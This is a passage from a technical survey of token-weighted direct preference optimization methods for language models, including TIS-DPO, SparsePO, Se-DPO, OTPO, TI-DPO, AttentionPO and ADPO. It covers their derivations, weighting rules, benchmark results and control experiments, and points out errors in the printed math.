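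Christopoulou and colleagues correctly state that SparsePO's mask must depend only on the reference model and earlier tokens, but their masks, as printed, do not meet this condition. The learned mask is computed from the reference model's hidden state at the token itself. Using the hidden state from one position earlier would fix this. Their other mask averages the reference model's activations and standardizes them over the whole response, so it depends on later tokens. Standardized values average zero, which implies that some weights are negative, and a negative KL coefficient would reward divergence from the reference model.

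| Weights | Current token | Later tokens | Paired response | Which response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADPO | Yes | No | No | No |
| SparsePO, learned mask | Yes | No | No | No |
| SparsePO, activation mask | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Se-DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TIS-DPO | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GAW-PO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these weights makes the weighted loss exact. They may still improve training, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

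### What a one-step derivation leaves behind

The SparsePO and Se-DPO papers solve a separate problem at each prefix instead of the full recursion, which leaves a partition function at every prefix, as in TDPO. Repeating TDPO's derivation with a beta that depends on the prefix replaces these terms with $\beta(s)$ times the forward KL. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same substitution in reinforcement learning, where the normalizer at each prefix becomes beta times the KL from the sampling model to the trained one.

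A one-step derivation therefore supports a loss that weights both the log-ratios and the KLs, as long as each token has the same weight in both. One version of SparsePO uses separate masks for the log-ratios and the KLs, so it doesn't follow from the derivation, even if both masks depend only on the prefix.

*Se-DPO* uses weighted log-ratios without a KL term. Its one-step problem counts only each token's immediate reward. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the partition functions generally don't cancel, even if the betas are fixed, and it calls the loss a "principled approximation". The full recursion doesn't justify the loss either, because Se-DPO's weights also depend on the current token's implicit reward and on the average over the response.

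### Two tokens with different betas

Suppose the chosen response has two tokens that matter, with betas of 0.2 and 0.05, and ignore the rejected response. The logit is $0.2\,\ell_1+0.05\,\ell_2$.

If we knew that each token should contribute 0.1, counting both its reward and the change in the value of the prefix, we could solve for the two log-ratios separately, getting 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.05 = 2. The token with the smaller beta has a log-ratio four times as large, as expected if beta sets how strongly the policy is held to the reference.

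But a preference pair provides information only about the sum. If both log-ratios start at zero and training takes small gradient steps on them, each step moves the first by 0.2 units for every 0.05 units it moves the second, so the first has moved four times as far by the time the logit reaches 0.2.

| | $\ell_1$ (beta 0.2) | $\ell_2$ (beta 0.05) | Contributions to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contribution known to be 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.100 + 0.100 |
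| Gradient steps on the sum | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.188 + 0.012 |

Both solutions fit the pair equally well. Gradient descent finds the one with the smallest sum of squared log-ratios. That solution mainly changes the log-ratio of the token with the larger coefficient, because the same change there has more effect on the logit.

Other pairs could in principle separate the two contributions. But training would then have to move the second token four times as far as the first with a quarter of the gradient, which would take roughly 16 times as many steps. With one pass over the data and few pairs that isolate a token, the weight probably serves mainly to set each token's share of the training signal.

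Ordinary beta behaves differently from a per-token weight, partly because of the optimizer. AdamW, which Se-DPO and GAW-PO use, and RMSprop, which TIS-DPO uses, divide the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Halving beta for every token therefore leaves the steps about the same size, but the model has to change more before the loss flattens. These optimizers can't compensate for unequal weights within a response, because they rescale the gradient only after it has been summed over tokens.

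The example also simplifies how a network learns. Saini and colleagues point out that equal coefficients don't imply equal gradients. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the total push on the logits at a token is proportional to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Before any weighting, this factor is 1.6 for a token with probability 0.2 and 0.02 for one with probability 0.99, an 80-fold difference.

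This is a problem for the developer from earlier, who wants to fix an answer's tone without changing a drug dosage. A high weight on the dosage would hold it in place at the optimum, but the dosage would also receive the largest push during training. A weight of zero would remove both the direct push and the hold, and the dosage's probability could still change through shared parameters. An explicit KL penalty on the dosage, outside the preference loss, would hold it in place more reliably.

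### The coefficient in three printed derivations

*TIS-DPO* starts from an objective that divides each token's advantage by its weight and subtracts beta times the KL. Multiplying through by the weight turns the KL coefficient into $\omega_t\beta$, so a larger weight keeps the policy closer to the reference model at that token. In the paper's example of a refusal to help with stolen customer data, the safety-related words of the chosen response have the largest weights. The derivation implies that these words should stay closest to the reference model, but the loss raises their probability more than that of any other words, which is the method's intended effect.

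The derivation also depends on treating the weights inconsistently. The theorem that defines them makes each weight a function of the current token's reward, but the appendix moves the weight outside an average over possible tokens on the grounds that it depends only on the position.

In SparsePO, the mask multiplies the KL penalty directly, so a larger value again keeps a token closer to the reference. Christopoulou and colleagues want a few important tokens to stay close to the reference while the others are free to move away, which they expect to increase diversity. But the same mask multiplies the log-ratios, so the tokens that are free to move get little or no direct push to do so. The derivation also requires mask values above some small positive number, but the function used for the learned mask can output exact zeros.

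*Se-DPO* gives the opposite interpretation, that a larger weight, or "credit", loosens the hold. It defines the credit as $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the token's own KL coefficient. But its reward equation, without the partition function, is

$$r_t=\beta_t\,\ell_t=\frac{\beta_t}{\beta}\,(\beta\,\ell_t)$$

The loss multiplies the credit by $\beta\ell_t$, so the credit should be $\beta_t/\beta$. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\beta_t$ is 0.05, the reward equation gives a credit of 0.5 and the printed definition gives 2. With the printed definition, the coefficient on the log-ratio would be 0.2 when it should be 0.05.

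This doesn't affect the algorithm or the benchmark results, because a small network outputs the credits directly and training never calculates $\beta_t$. The credits are motivated by a result about minimizing noise in the logit, which only requires them to be non-negative, so it doesn't depend on the inversion either.

The inversion affects the claim that Se-DPO gives high-credit tokens a larger "KL budget". In Se-DPO's own reward equation, a token with a credit of 2 has twice the usual penalty. High-credit tokens may well move further during training, but that would be because they receive a larger push.

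### Why weights often average one

The weights and beta enter the loss only as a product, so doubling every weight is the same as doubling beta. If a method changes the average weight, comparing it with DPO at the same beta mixes the effect of weighting some tokens more than others with the effect of changing beta. Weights with a mean of one keep the average coefficient at beta.

ADPO doesn't rescale its weights. Its masks covered 36% to 41% of the tokens in held-out responses, depending on the tokenizer, so the average coefficient falls to about 0.6 beta. GAW-PO's formula limits the weights in rejected responses to between 0.27 and 0.73, so even the tokens it penalizes most get less than three quarters of DPO's penalty. To check whether this reduction explained their results, Dutulescu and colleagues tried random weights and uniform weights with the same mean. Both did worse than the gradient-based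 weights, so the choice of tokens matters too.

Reducing the weights on only one response also changes what the loss rewards. Standard DPO's loss does not change when both log-ratios fall by the same amount. With beta at 0.1 and a weight of 0.5 on every rejected token, a fall of ten nats in both lowers the logit by 0.5, which raises the loss. Giving every rejected token the same reduced weight is enough to discourage the shared fall, so it is a good control for weights that vary by token.

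When the weights are learned, normalization also stops the network from lowering the loss by rescaling them all. *Se-DPO* explains that without it the network could shrink every credit towards zero and "trivially reduce the DPO loss", but this works only for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. With all weights at zero, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, as Saini and colleagues note for pairs whose tokens are all masked. A correctly ranked pair with a logit of 0.8 has a loss of 0.37, and shrinking its weights would raise that. Doubling them would cut the loss to 0.18 without improving the language model, so once most pairs are ranked correctly, the network is more likely to inflate the weights than to shrink them. A fixed mean prevents both, although the network can still lower the loss by moving weight towards tokens that already have favourable log-ratios.

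Se-DPO divides each token's weight by the mean weight in its response, so the weights sum to the number of tokens and long responses still count for more, as in DPO. If a mask keeps only one token in ten, this rule would raise the weight of each remaining token to ten. It also makes every weight depend on later tokens, so a shared opening can have different weights in the two responses. Dividing by a constant estimated once from the whole dataset would keep the average weight near one and still meet the condition that a token's weight depend only on its prefix.

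## Weights fixed before training

Many per-token weights come from a rule that engineers choose before training and that the preference loss never adjusts. The rules use different proxies for a token's importance: its estimated reward, its similarity in meaning to the other response, its influence on the model's output, its position, or its rarity.

A short example pair helps compare the weighting rules. A user asks "What is 17 + 8?" The chosen response is "The total is 25." and the rejected one is "The total is 24." The tokenizer for the open Qwen2.5 models makes each digit a separate token, so the responses are identical up to the last digit. In ordinary DPO, the tokens before that digit cancel, which leaves the "5", the "4", and the full stop and end marker after each. A useful rule should give the "5" and the "4" a lot of weight.

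### The ideal dataset in TIS-DPO

*TIS-DPO* (ICLR 2025) weights tokens by estimated reward. It starts from an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward $R^*$ at every prefix $s$, so no position matters more than another. Real data aren't like this, so the method uses importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to imitate samples from another.

Among all datasets with that property, the closest to the real data $D$ in KL divergence is

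$$D^*(y_t\mid s)=\frac{D(y_t\mid s)}{w(s,y_t)},\qquad w(s,y_t)=k\,\exp\!\big(\mu\,r(s,y_t)\big)$$

where $r$ is the token's reward, and the constants $k$ and $\mu$ depend on the prefix. This is the exponential weight from the previous section, with $\mu$ at 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones.

With these signs, the ideal dataset oddly has worse chosen responses and better rejected ones than the real data. Suppose that at some prefix, half the chosen responses continue with a token with reward 1 and half with a token with reward 0. With $\mu$ at 1, only 27% continue with the better token in the ideal dataset, so the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.27. For the same mix in rejected responses, with $\mu$ at −1, the average rises to 0.73. Using the same $\mu$ at every prefix also makes $R^*$ vary between prefixes, contrary to its definition.

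The weights make more sense as a heuristic that concentrates training on the good tokens in a chosen response and the bad tokens in a rejected one.

### What the noise bound shows

*TIS-DPO* motivates the ideal dataset with a bound on how often a preference pair is "noisy", meaning that the chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the average token rewards, $n_w$ and $n_l$ the lengths, and $c_w$ and $c_l$ the widths of the ranges that the token rewards can span. Then

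$$P(S_w\le S_l)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[S_w]-\mathbb{E}[S_l]\big)^2}{c_w^2/n_w+c_l^2/n_l}\right)$$

For two 100-token responses whose expected average rewards differ by 0.2, the bound is 0.018 if token rewards span a range of 1, and 0.37 if they span a range of 2. Wider ranges loosen the bound, while longer responses and a larger difference in average reward tighten it. The main text of the paper wrongly links a larger difference to more noise, but the proof in the appendix is correct.

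The bound does little to justify the weights. It is only an upper limit, and its proof assumes that token rewards are independent, which is unlikely within a sentence. Reweighting the data also leaves every token possible, so it doesn't change the ranges. It can change only the difference in expected reward, which the signs of $\mu$ tend to shrink.

### Estimating the weights with contrasting models

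Nobody knows the true token rewards, so the method estimates them from two language models, $\pi^+$, which favours good responses, and $\pi^-$, which favours bad ones:

$$w_t=k\,\exp\!\left(\mu\;\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid s)}{\pi^-(y_t\mid s)},\,L,\,U\right)\right)$$

The clamp uses the limits from the previous section, $L$ = −0.5 and $U$ = 1.5, because unbounded importance weights make training unstable. With $k$ = 1, the largest possible weight is 4.48 in a chosen response and 1.65 in a rejected one. In one experiment, widening the limits to −4 and 8 lowered the share of safe answers from 96.7% to 91.8%.

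The paper tries three ways to build the two models:

- Prompts. The same model receives an instruction to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one. This requires no training.
- Supervised training. One copy of the model trains on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones.
- Forward and reversed DPO. One copy trains with DPO on the normal pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

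In the arithmetic pair, a good estimate would give the "5" a weight of 4.48 and the "4" a weight of 1.65. But a harmless and a harmful assistant could easily both answer that 17 + 8 is 25, in which case the estimate from prompts would give the digits ordinary weights. The estimate from trained models might be better if the preference data include enough arithmetic.

### Results of TIS-DPO

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, trained on Anthropic HH and PKU-SafeRLHF (a collection of safety comparisons). For harmful requests, the table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled safe.

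| Method | Llama 2, PKU | Llama 2, HH | Mistral, PKU | Mistral, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| TIS-DPO with prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO with supervised training | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO with forward and reversed DPO | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

Weights from forward and reversed DPO did best in every test. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to plain DPO's in 79% to 85% of comparisons, and helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Weights from prompts gave no clear benefit. The exact Llama 2 scores for the prompt-based weights are uncertain because all eight scores other than the win rates are identical to those printed for TDPO, probably through a copying error.

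The prompts worked better when the model wrote the training pairs itself under the same two instructions. With these pairs, 68.3% of answers were safe, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for the version with forward and reversed DPO. The paper attributes the weaker earlier results to a mismatch between the dataset's text and the model's own.

The researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the dataset's preferred summaries. Both trained versions of TIS-DPO beat the baselines across sampling temperatures, and the version using forward and reversed DPO again did better. During training, DPO's rewards for chosen and rejected responses both fell, while TIS-DPO's reward for chosen responses rose. The two methods' rewards aren't directly comparable, because TIS-DPO's includes the weights and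 can rise even when the chosen response becomes less likely.

The gain was smaller in general chat. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, the average MT-Bench score was 7.3, compared with 6.6 for DPO.

TIS-DPO needs about three times as much computation as DPO, because it trains two extra models. Three epochs of DPO reached only 79.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF with Llama 2, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the safety results. TIS-DPO was also less affected by bad labels. When the researchers swapped the responses in 20% of the pairs, DPO lost 9.2 percentage points and TIS-DPO lost 3.5.

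To check the weights, the researchers asked GPT-4 which words made a response harmless. On average, these words had higher TIS-DPO weights than 88% of the tokens in the response when the weights were estimated with forward and reversed DPO, 78% with supervised training and 69% with prompts. The three methods ranked in the same order on safety, which suggests that better weight estimates help.

### Reward estimates in TGDPO and SePO

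*TGDPO* (token-level reward guidance for DPO, 2025) replaces $\beta$ with $\beta f(\hat r_t)$, where $\hat r_t$ is an existing estimate of the token's reward and $f$ is any positive function. In practice, the estimate is the implicit token reward from a DPO model, so the method needs an extra DPO run if no suitable model exists. The paper reports gains of up to 7.5 points in MT-Bench win rate, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. It also reports that the model still performs well after the loss has converged, which is unusual for preference training.

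The derivation divides each token's unknown true reward by $\beta f(\hat r_t)$, then solves a separate problem at each prefix:

$$r_t=\beta f(\hat r_t)\,\ell_t+\beta f(\hat r_t)\log Z(s_t)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the token log-ratio. Because $f$ depends on the current token, the last term differs even between alternative tokens at the same prefix. *TGDPO* needs a separate argument to eliminate that term. The policy is also optimal for a distorted reward, in which a token with $f = 2$ gets half its true reward.

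Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, turned the estimate into a mask. Their method, SePO, trains a small "oracle" model with DPO on part of the data and scores every token by its log-ratio between the oracle and the oracle's reference model. It keeps the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen response, $K_w$, and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected response, $K_l$. The loss is

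$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{|K_w|}\sum_{t\in K_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid s^w_t)-\frac{\gamma}{|K_l|}\sum_{t\in K_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid s^l_t)\right)$$

where $\gamma$ scales the scores. The main training run has no reference model, so it saves memory but nothing in the loss holds the model near its starting point. Yang and colleagues report that SePO beat the baselines on three benchmarks with five models, and that an oracle could select tokens for a model with up to 16.8 times as many parameters. Since SePO also averages over tokens and drops the reference model, these results can't be credited to the mask alone.

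Part of the evidence for masking comes from rewards that GPT-4 assigned to individual tokens in 1,000 examples. In chat, the top 35.6% of tokens in chosen responses accounted for 80% of the reward. In question answering, about half the tokens were needed to reach the same share. The reward is unevenly distributed, but a mask that keeps only 30% of tokens would still discard more than 20% of it in both tasks.

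The paper also presents a theorem that an oracle trained on a random subset gives a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The proof relies on the assumption that unbiased data produce an unbiased policy, which doesn't follow, because a trained policy is not a simple average of its data.

In the arithmetic pair, a 30% mask keeps about two tokens per response. If the oracle has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, the "5" and the "4" should be among them. The other token could differ between the responses, such as "total" in one and "is" in the other, and then shared words would no longer cancel. The mask's usefulness therefore depends on the accuracy of single-token scores, for which the evidence is mixed, as discussed in the earlier section on implicit rewards.

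### Similarity of meaning

In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) give more weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response. They argue that two answers to the same question will probably share the parts that address it, much as a majority vote picks out the most likely answer.

Their method, OTPO, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Each token in the chosen response is a pile, each token in the rejected response is a destination, and the cost of moving between them is the distance between the model's last-layer hidden states. The algorithm finds a plan $\Gamma$ in which $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from token $i$ to token $j$. It minimizes the total cost plus penalties that keep the plan smooth and the weights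 near one. The weights are then

$$\omega^w_i=\tau\,\frac{\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}},\qquad \omega^l_j=\tau\,\frac{\sum_i\Gamma_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}},\qquad \tau=\min(n_w,n_l)$$

Unlike in DPO, both responses therefore have the same total weight, equal to the length of the shorter one. The method needs no extra model, and solving for the plan adds little to training time.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, OTPO scored 53.37 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.14 for DPO. Its ordinary win rate was lower than DPO's, at 47.58 compared with 51.52, because its answers were shorter. In three other combinations of model and dataset, the length-controlled gain was 0.5 to 1.7 points. Two human experts preferred OTPO's answers to the starting model's on 62% and 64% of 50 questions, compared with 46% and 50% for DPO. However, the two experts' judgements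 correlated at only 0.37.

The assumption is unhelpful for the arithmetic pair. The words "The total is 2" have identical hidden states in both responses, so they match exactly and receive the most weight, but their log-ratios largely cancel. The "5" and the "4" probably match fairly well, since they play the same role, but each still gets less weight than the shared words. OTPO is better suited to pairs where one response contains a long digression, which it can down-weight because nothing in the other response resembles it.

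### Influence on the output

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how strongly each token affects the model's final prediction. TI-DPO takes the largest logit at the last position and computes its gradient with respect to the embedding of each token, the vector that represents the token inside the model. The sum of the absolute values of that gradient is the token's importance, $I_t$. The weight mixes this with a bell curve $P_t$ that peaks in the middle of the response:

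$$w_t=\lambda\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_u I_u}+(1-\lambda)\,P_t$$

Only the weighting rule is fixed in advance, because the training algorithm recalculates the weights for each batch. It also generates a third response and adds a "triplet" loss, which penalizes the model unless the token log-ratios of that response are closer to those of the chosen response than to those of the rejected one. Both steps slow training.

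TI-DPO averaged 62.3 across six benchmarks and three base models, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The paper also proves that the weights reduce noise in the loss, but the proof assumes the weights are already low on unimportant tokens.

The gradient has no direct connection to the preference. In the arithmetic pair, the model last predicts the end of the sentence, and it would do so just as confidently after "24" as after "25". The digit could therefore score low even though it determines which answer is right.

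Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask about the preference directly. Their method, AttentionPO, shows both responses to the reference model and asks which is better. The model's verdict is a single token, "A" or "B". Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens, and the weights $a_t$ are the amounts of attention from the verdict to each response token in the last layer. The method averages over attention heads and over both orders of the responses, then scales the weights so that they average one:

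$$\omega_t=n\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_u a_u}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the response. The method requires two extra forward passes per pair. Models tend to attend heavily to the first token regardless of what it is, so AttentionPO resets that token's weight to the average.

The weights are very uneven. In the chosen responses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which average 357 tokens, the largest weight is typically about 33 times the mean. Words such as "Yes", "No", "False" and "doesn't" have some of the largest weights.

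| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 49.02 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | OTPO | 51.26 | 6.91 | 52.60 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TI-DPO | 35.41 | 6.80 | 38.73 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AttentionPO | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT | DPO | 22.88 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT | OTPO | 24.24 | 6.22 | 46.31 |
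| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT | TI-DPO | 9.94 | 5.29 | 10.14 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT | AttentionPO | 21.55 | 6.52 | 49.72 |

AttentionPO made a big gain on AlpacaEval 2 only with the Instruct model, and on Arena-Hard only with the other model. TI-DPO scored far below DPO on both benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with its own paper. The scaling of its weights may be part of the problem. If both parts of its formula are distributions, the weights in a 200-token response average 0.005, but most of the weights plotted in the TI-DPO paper fall between 0.2 and 0.8.

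AttentionPO seems well suited to finding the wrong digit, since the model reads both answers together and they differ only in "25" versus "24". Its verdict doesn't need to be correct, as long as the model attends to the digits while reaching it. But by the last layer, information about the digit may have spread to later tokens such as the full stop, and the model could attend to those instead. Huang and colleagues also prompted the model to rate parts of each response in words. With only about 10,000 usable pairs, this raised the Arena-Hard score to 61.41, though it did slightly worse than attention on the other two tests.

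### Position

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) gives later tokens less weight, with the rate of decay set by a parameter $\gamma$, on the premise that early tokens contribute more to preference optimization. The rule adds almost no computation, and the paper reports consistent improvements over DPO across benchmarks and model types.

Weighting by position is the only rule here that clearly meets the condition from the previous section, because a token's position depends only on its prefix. With the usual geometric decay, $\omega_t=\gamma^{t-1}$, the weighted loss is just as well justified as DPO. It corresponds to an objective whose KL penalty weakens over the response.

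Other methods make conflicting assumptions about position. TI-DPO gives more weight to the middle of a response, citing evidence that language models neglect the middle of long inputs. That evidence concerns how models process input, so it doesn't show that the middle of an answer matters more to the people judging it. The weights in *TIS-DPO* tend to rise towards the end of long responses. The paper treats this as a bias of the DPO-trained models and tests a decay factor to correct it.

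A token's position doesn't show whether a digit is wrong. With $\gamma$ at 0.98, the last digit of "The total is 25." has a weight of 0.90 because it is the sixth token. If the model showed its working first and the digit were the hundredth token, the weight would be 0.14.

### Rarity

Saini and colleagues, whose ADPO mask the previous section introduced, assume that very common tokens carry little information about which response is better. They count the tokens in both responses of 4,000 training pairs and mask every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total.

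The mask adds only a counting step. On AlpacaEval 2, the mask raised the length-controlled score from 49.72 to 52.78 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 50.43 to 53.06 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gains on Arena-Hard were 1.3 and 1.6 points.

To test the assumption, they deleted tokens from Anthropic HH responses and scored what remained with a reward model. The reward model agreed with the human label 67.8% of the time on complete responses, 51.7% with only the common tokens (hardly better than guessing), and 61.4% with only the other tokens. When they deleted the same number of tokens at random, agreement was 56.7%. Common tokens therefore carry less information on average, at least in this dataset.

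The average hides a serious problem with pairs that differ only in masked tokens. The paper's short list of masked tokens contains function words, punctuation, formatting and spaces, but the full list for Qwen2.5 also includes the digits 0 to 5 and the end marker. In the arithmetic pair, the mask removes the "5", the "4" and everything after them. Only shared text remains, and it cancels, so the loss stays at $\log 2$ and the model learns nothing from the pair. The mask for Llama 3 would keep the difference, because its tokenizer treats "25" and "24" as single tokens and neither is on its list. But that list includes the digits 1 to 4, so a pair that differed only in a "3" and a "4" would have the same problem.

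### Random and uniform weights

Four of the papers tested whether the choice of tokens mattered by replacing their weights with random or uniform ones. TIS-DPO reports the percentage of safe answers, OTPO and ADPO report the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, and TI-DPO reports an average over six benchmark categories.

| Method | Baseline | Uniform weights | Random weights or mask | Method's own weights |
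|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | 74.4 (DPO) | 74.9 | 21 | 96.7 |
| OTPO | 48.14 (DPO) | 52.60 | not tested | 53.37 |
| TI-DPO | 54.0 (starting model) | 56.6 | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| ADPO | 50.43 (DPO) | same as DPO | 50.18 | 53.06 |

The most informative control comes from OTPO, which seems to work mainly by correcting for length. The control weights all tokens within a response equally and gives both responses the same total weight. Equalizing the totals alone produced 85% of the improvement over DPO. When Li and colleagues instead kept the transport weights but let each response's total match its own length, the score was 48.51, barely above DPO.

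The random control in *TIS-DPO* is less informative than its result suggests. The paper describes the weights as random numbers between the score limits, $L$ and $U$. If that is accurate, a quarter of the weights were negative, and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction. Equal weights are a better control, but they give every token in both responses a weight of one, whereas the estimated weights can give the chosen response more weight overall. Using one uniform weight for chosen responses and another for rejected responses, each matching the average estimated weight for that side, would separate the effect of this overall difference from the effect of weighting tokens individually.

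The full TI-DPO method beat uniform weights by about four points, and removing the triplet loss lowered the score by 2.4 points. This is reasonable evidence that the weights helped on that 3-billion-parameter model, but a good part of the gain came from the bell curve. Without the curve, the average was 58.5.

ADPO's random mask covers 50 token types, like the real one. Most types in a large vocabulary are rare, so a random mask of that size removes almost nothing, and its result is bound to resemble DPO's. In a separate count with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, Saini and colleagues needed about 21,000 random types to cover as many tokens as their mask did, but they reported no training with masks that large. They also chose a beta of 0.01 for both DPO and ADPO, the lowest value they tried. Since the mask cuts the average coefficient to about 0.006, DPO might also have improved with a smaller beta.

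The choice of threshold raises further doubts. Masking about 25 token types gave a score of 48.15 and masking about 100 gave 42.70, both worse than masking none. If common tokens were simply noise, masking half of them should have given part of the benefit.

AttentionPO's main comparisons include no such control. AttentionPO used a beta of 0.005 and its own learning rate, while DPO used settings from an earlier paper, so part of AttentionPO's 11.8-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 could come from the difference in settings. Shuffling the attention weights within each response would be a simple test, because it would change only which tokens receive which weights and would keep the weights' average, their unevenness and the response length the same.

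## Weights and masks that change during training

Most of the weights described so far stay fixed throughout training, even though the model changes. Other methods recalculate the weights during training. Some train a small network to produce them, using the same preference loss that trains the language model. Others apply a fixed formula to the language model's current probabilities. Both approaches create a feedback loop, because the weights affect how the model changes, which in turn affects the weights.

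### How the loss can fall without learning

When the preference loss trains the token weights, it can fall while the language model stays the same. Suppose a chosen response has two tokens with log-ratios of 3 and −5, the rejected response has log-ratios of zero, and beta is 0.1. With equal weights of 1, the logit is −0.2, so the pair is ranked wrongly and the loss is 0.80. Weights of 1.8 and 0.2 raise the logit to 0.44 and cut the loss to 0.50, so the pair now counts as correctly ranked. But the model doesn't use these weights when it generates text, so its responses are no better.

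The loop can also reinforce early mistakes. For a token in the chosen response with weight $\omega_t$ and log-ratio $\ell_t$, gradient descent pushes in the directions

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\omega_t}=\beta(1-p)\,\ell_t,\qquad -\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\ell_t}=\beta(1-p)\,\omega_t$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the human choice. A positive log-ratio raises the weight, and a larger weight raises the log-ratio faster, so a small early lead can grow. If training has wrongly made a good token less likely, that token loses weight, and training then does less to correct it.

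### SparsePO's two masks

SparsePO can use the same mask or different masks for the token log-ratios and the token KLs. Christopoulou and colleagues tried two ways of computing the masks.

The first, MaPO, computes its mask by averaging the reference model's standardized activations over all feed-forward, residual and attention layers. The reference model is frozen, so the mask never changes, which makes MaPO another fixed weighting rule.

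The other version learns the mask. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the reference model's hidden state at token $t$ in layer $l$, then

$$m_t^{(l)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_t^{(l)}\cdot w^{(l)}+b^{(l)}\big),\qquad m_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l o_l\,m_t^{(l)}\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the mask sparse. The hidden states are fixed, but $w$, $b$ and $o$ train along with the language model. The derivation assumes mask values of at most one, but ReLU's output has no upper limit.

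Christopoulou and colleagues first used separate mask networks for the chosen and rejected responses, but these overfitted, so they switched to a shared one. Separate networks make it easy to raise the logit by masking all chosen responses differently from all rejected ones. If training has made most tokens in both responses less likely, mask values near zero on every chosen response and large values on every rejected response would produce a high logit for every pair.

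They then tracked sparsity, the share of zeros in a mask, while training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews on IMDb. The log-ratio mask always started at about 80% zeros. Its sparsity rose slightly and then fell steadily, to as low as 20% by the end of training. Beta affected how fast it fell, but the trend reversed above 0.8. The KL mask became sparser as beta rose, and at low beta it had fewer than 20% zeros.

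Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the log-ratio mask first selects the words that matter most for sentiment and then gradually includes more. But an unnormalized mask would probably include more words anyway, because larger weights lower the loss once the model ranks most pairs correctly. The initial 80% is also hard to attribute to learning, since the network had barely trained.

Christopoulou and colleagues' explanation of the KL mask is less convincing. They say that a sparser mask at high beta allows fewer tokens to diverge, which lowers the KL. But a zero in this mask removes the KL term for that token, so it should leave the token freer to diverge. More likely, both masks were sparse at high beta, which left little signal to move the model. They note that this hindered learning.

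The masks behaved differently on code, where the researchers trained StarCoder-1B on pairs of Python programs, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The log-ratio mask had far fewer zeros than the KL mask, and the sparsity of each stayed within a range of about 4 to 6 percentage points during training. Sparsity may have changed little because most of a program has to be right for it to run, but the masks may also have had little opportunity to change with only 183 training problems. The best sparsity was 20% to 40% for code and summaries, and 60% to 80% for helpfulness.

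### Token credit in Se-DPO

*Se-DPO* starts from the idea that each implicit token reward is a noisy measurement of a true reward $r^*_t$, with noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. It looks for the weights, or credits, that minimize the variance of the logit, $\sum_t c_t^2\sigma_t^2$, while holding $\sum_t c_t|r^*_t|$ constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c_t\propto\frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

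For example, if two tokens have true rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 and noise variances of 0.04 and 0.01, their ratios of reward to variance are 7.5 and 10. Scaling these to a mean of one gives credits of 0.86 and 1.14. The token with the smaller reward gets more credit because its measurement is more reliable.

The constraint uses the absolute value of each reward, but the logit sums the signed rewards. A bad token in a chosen response therefore gets as much credit as a good token with a reward of the same size. If the constraint preserved the signed total instead, the best non-negative credit for the bad token would be zero.

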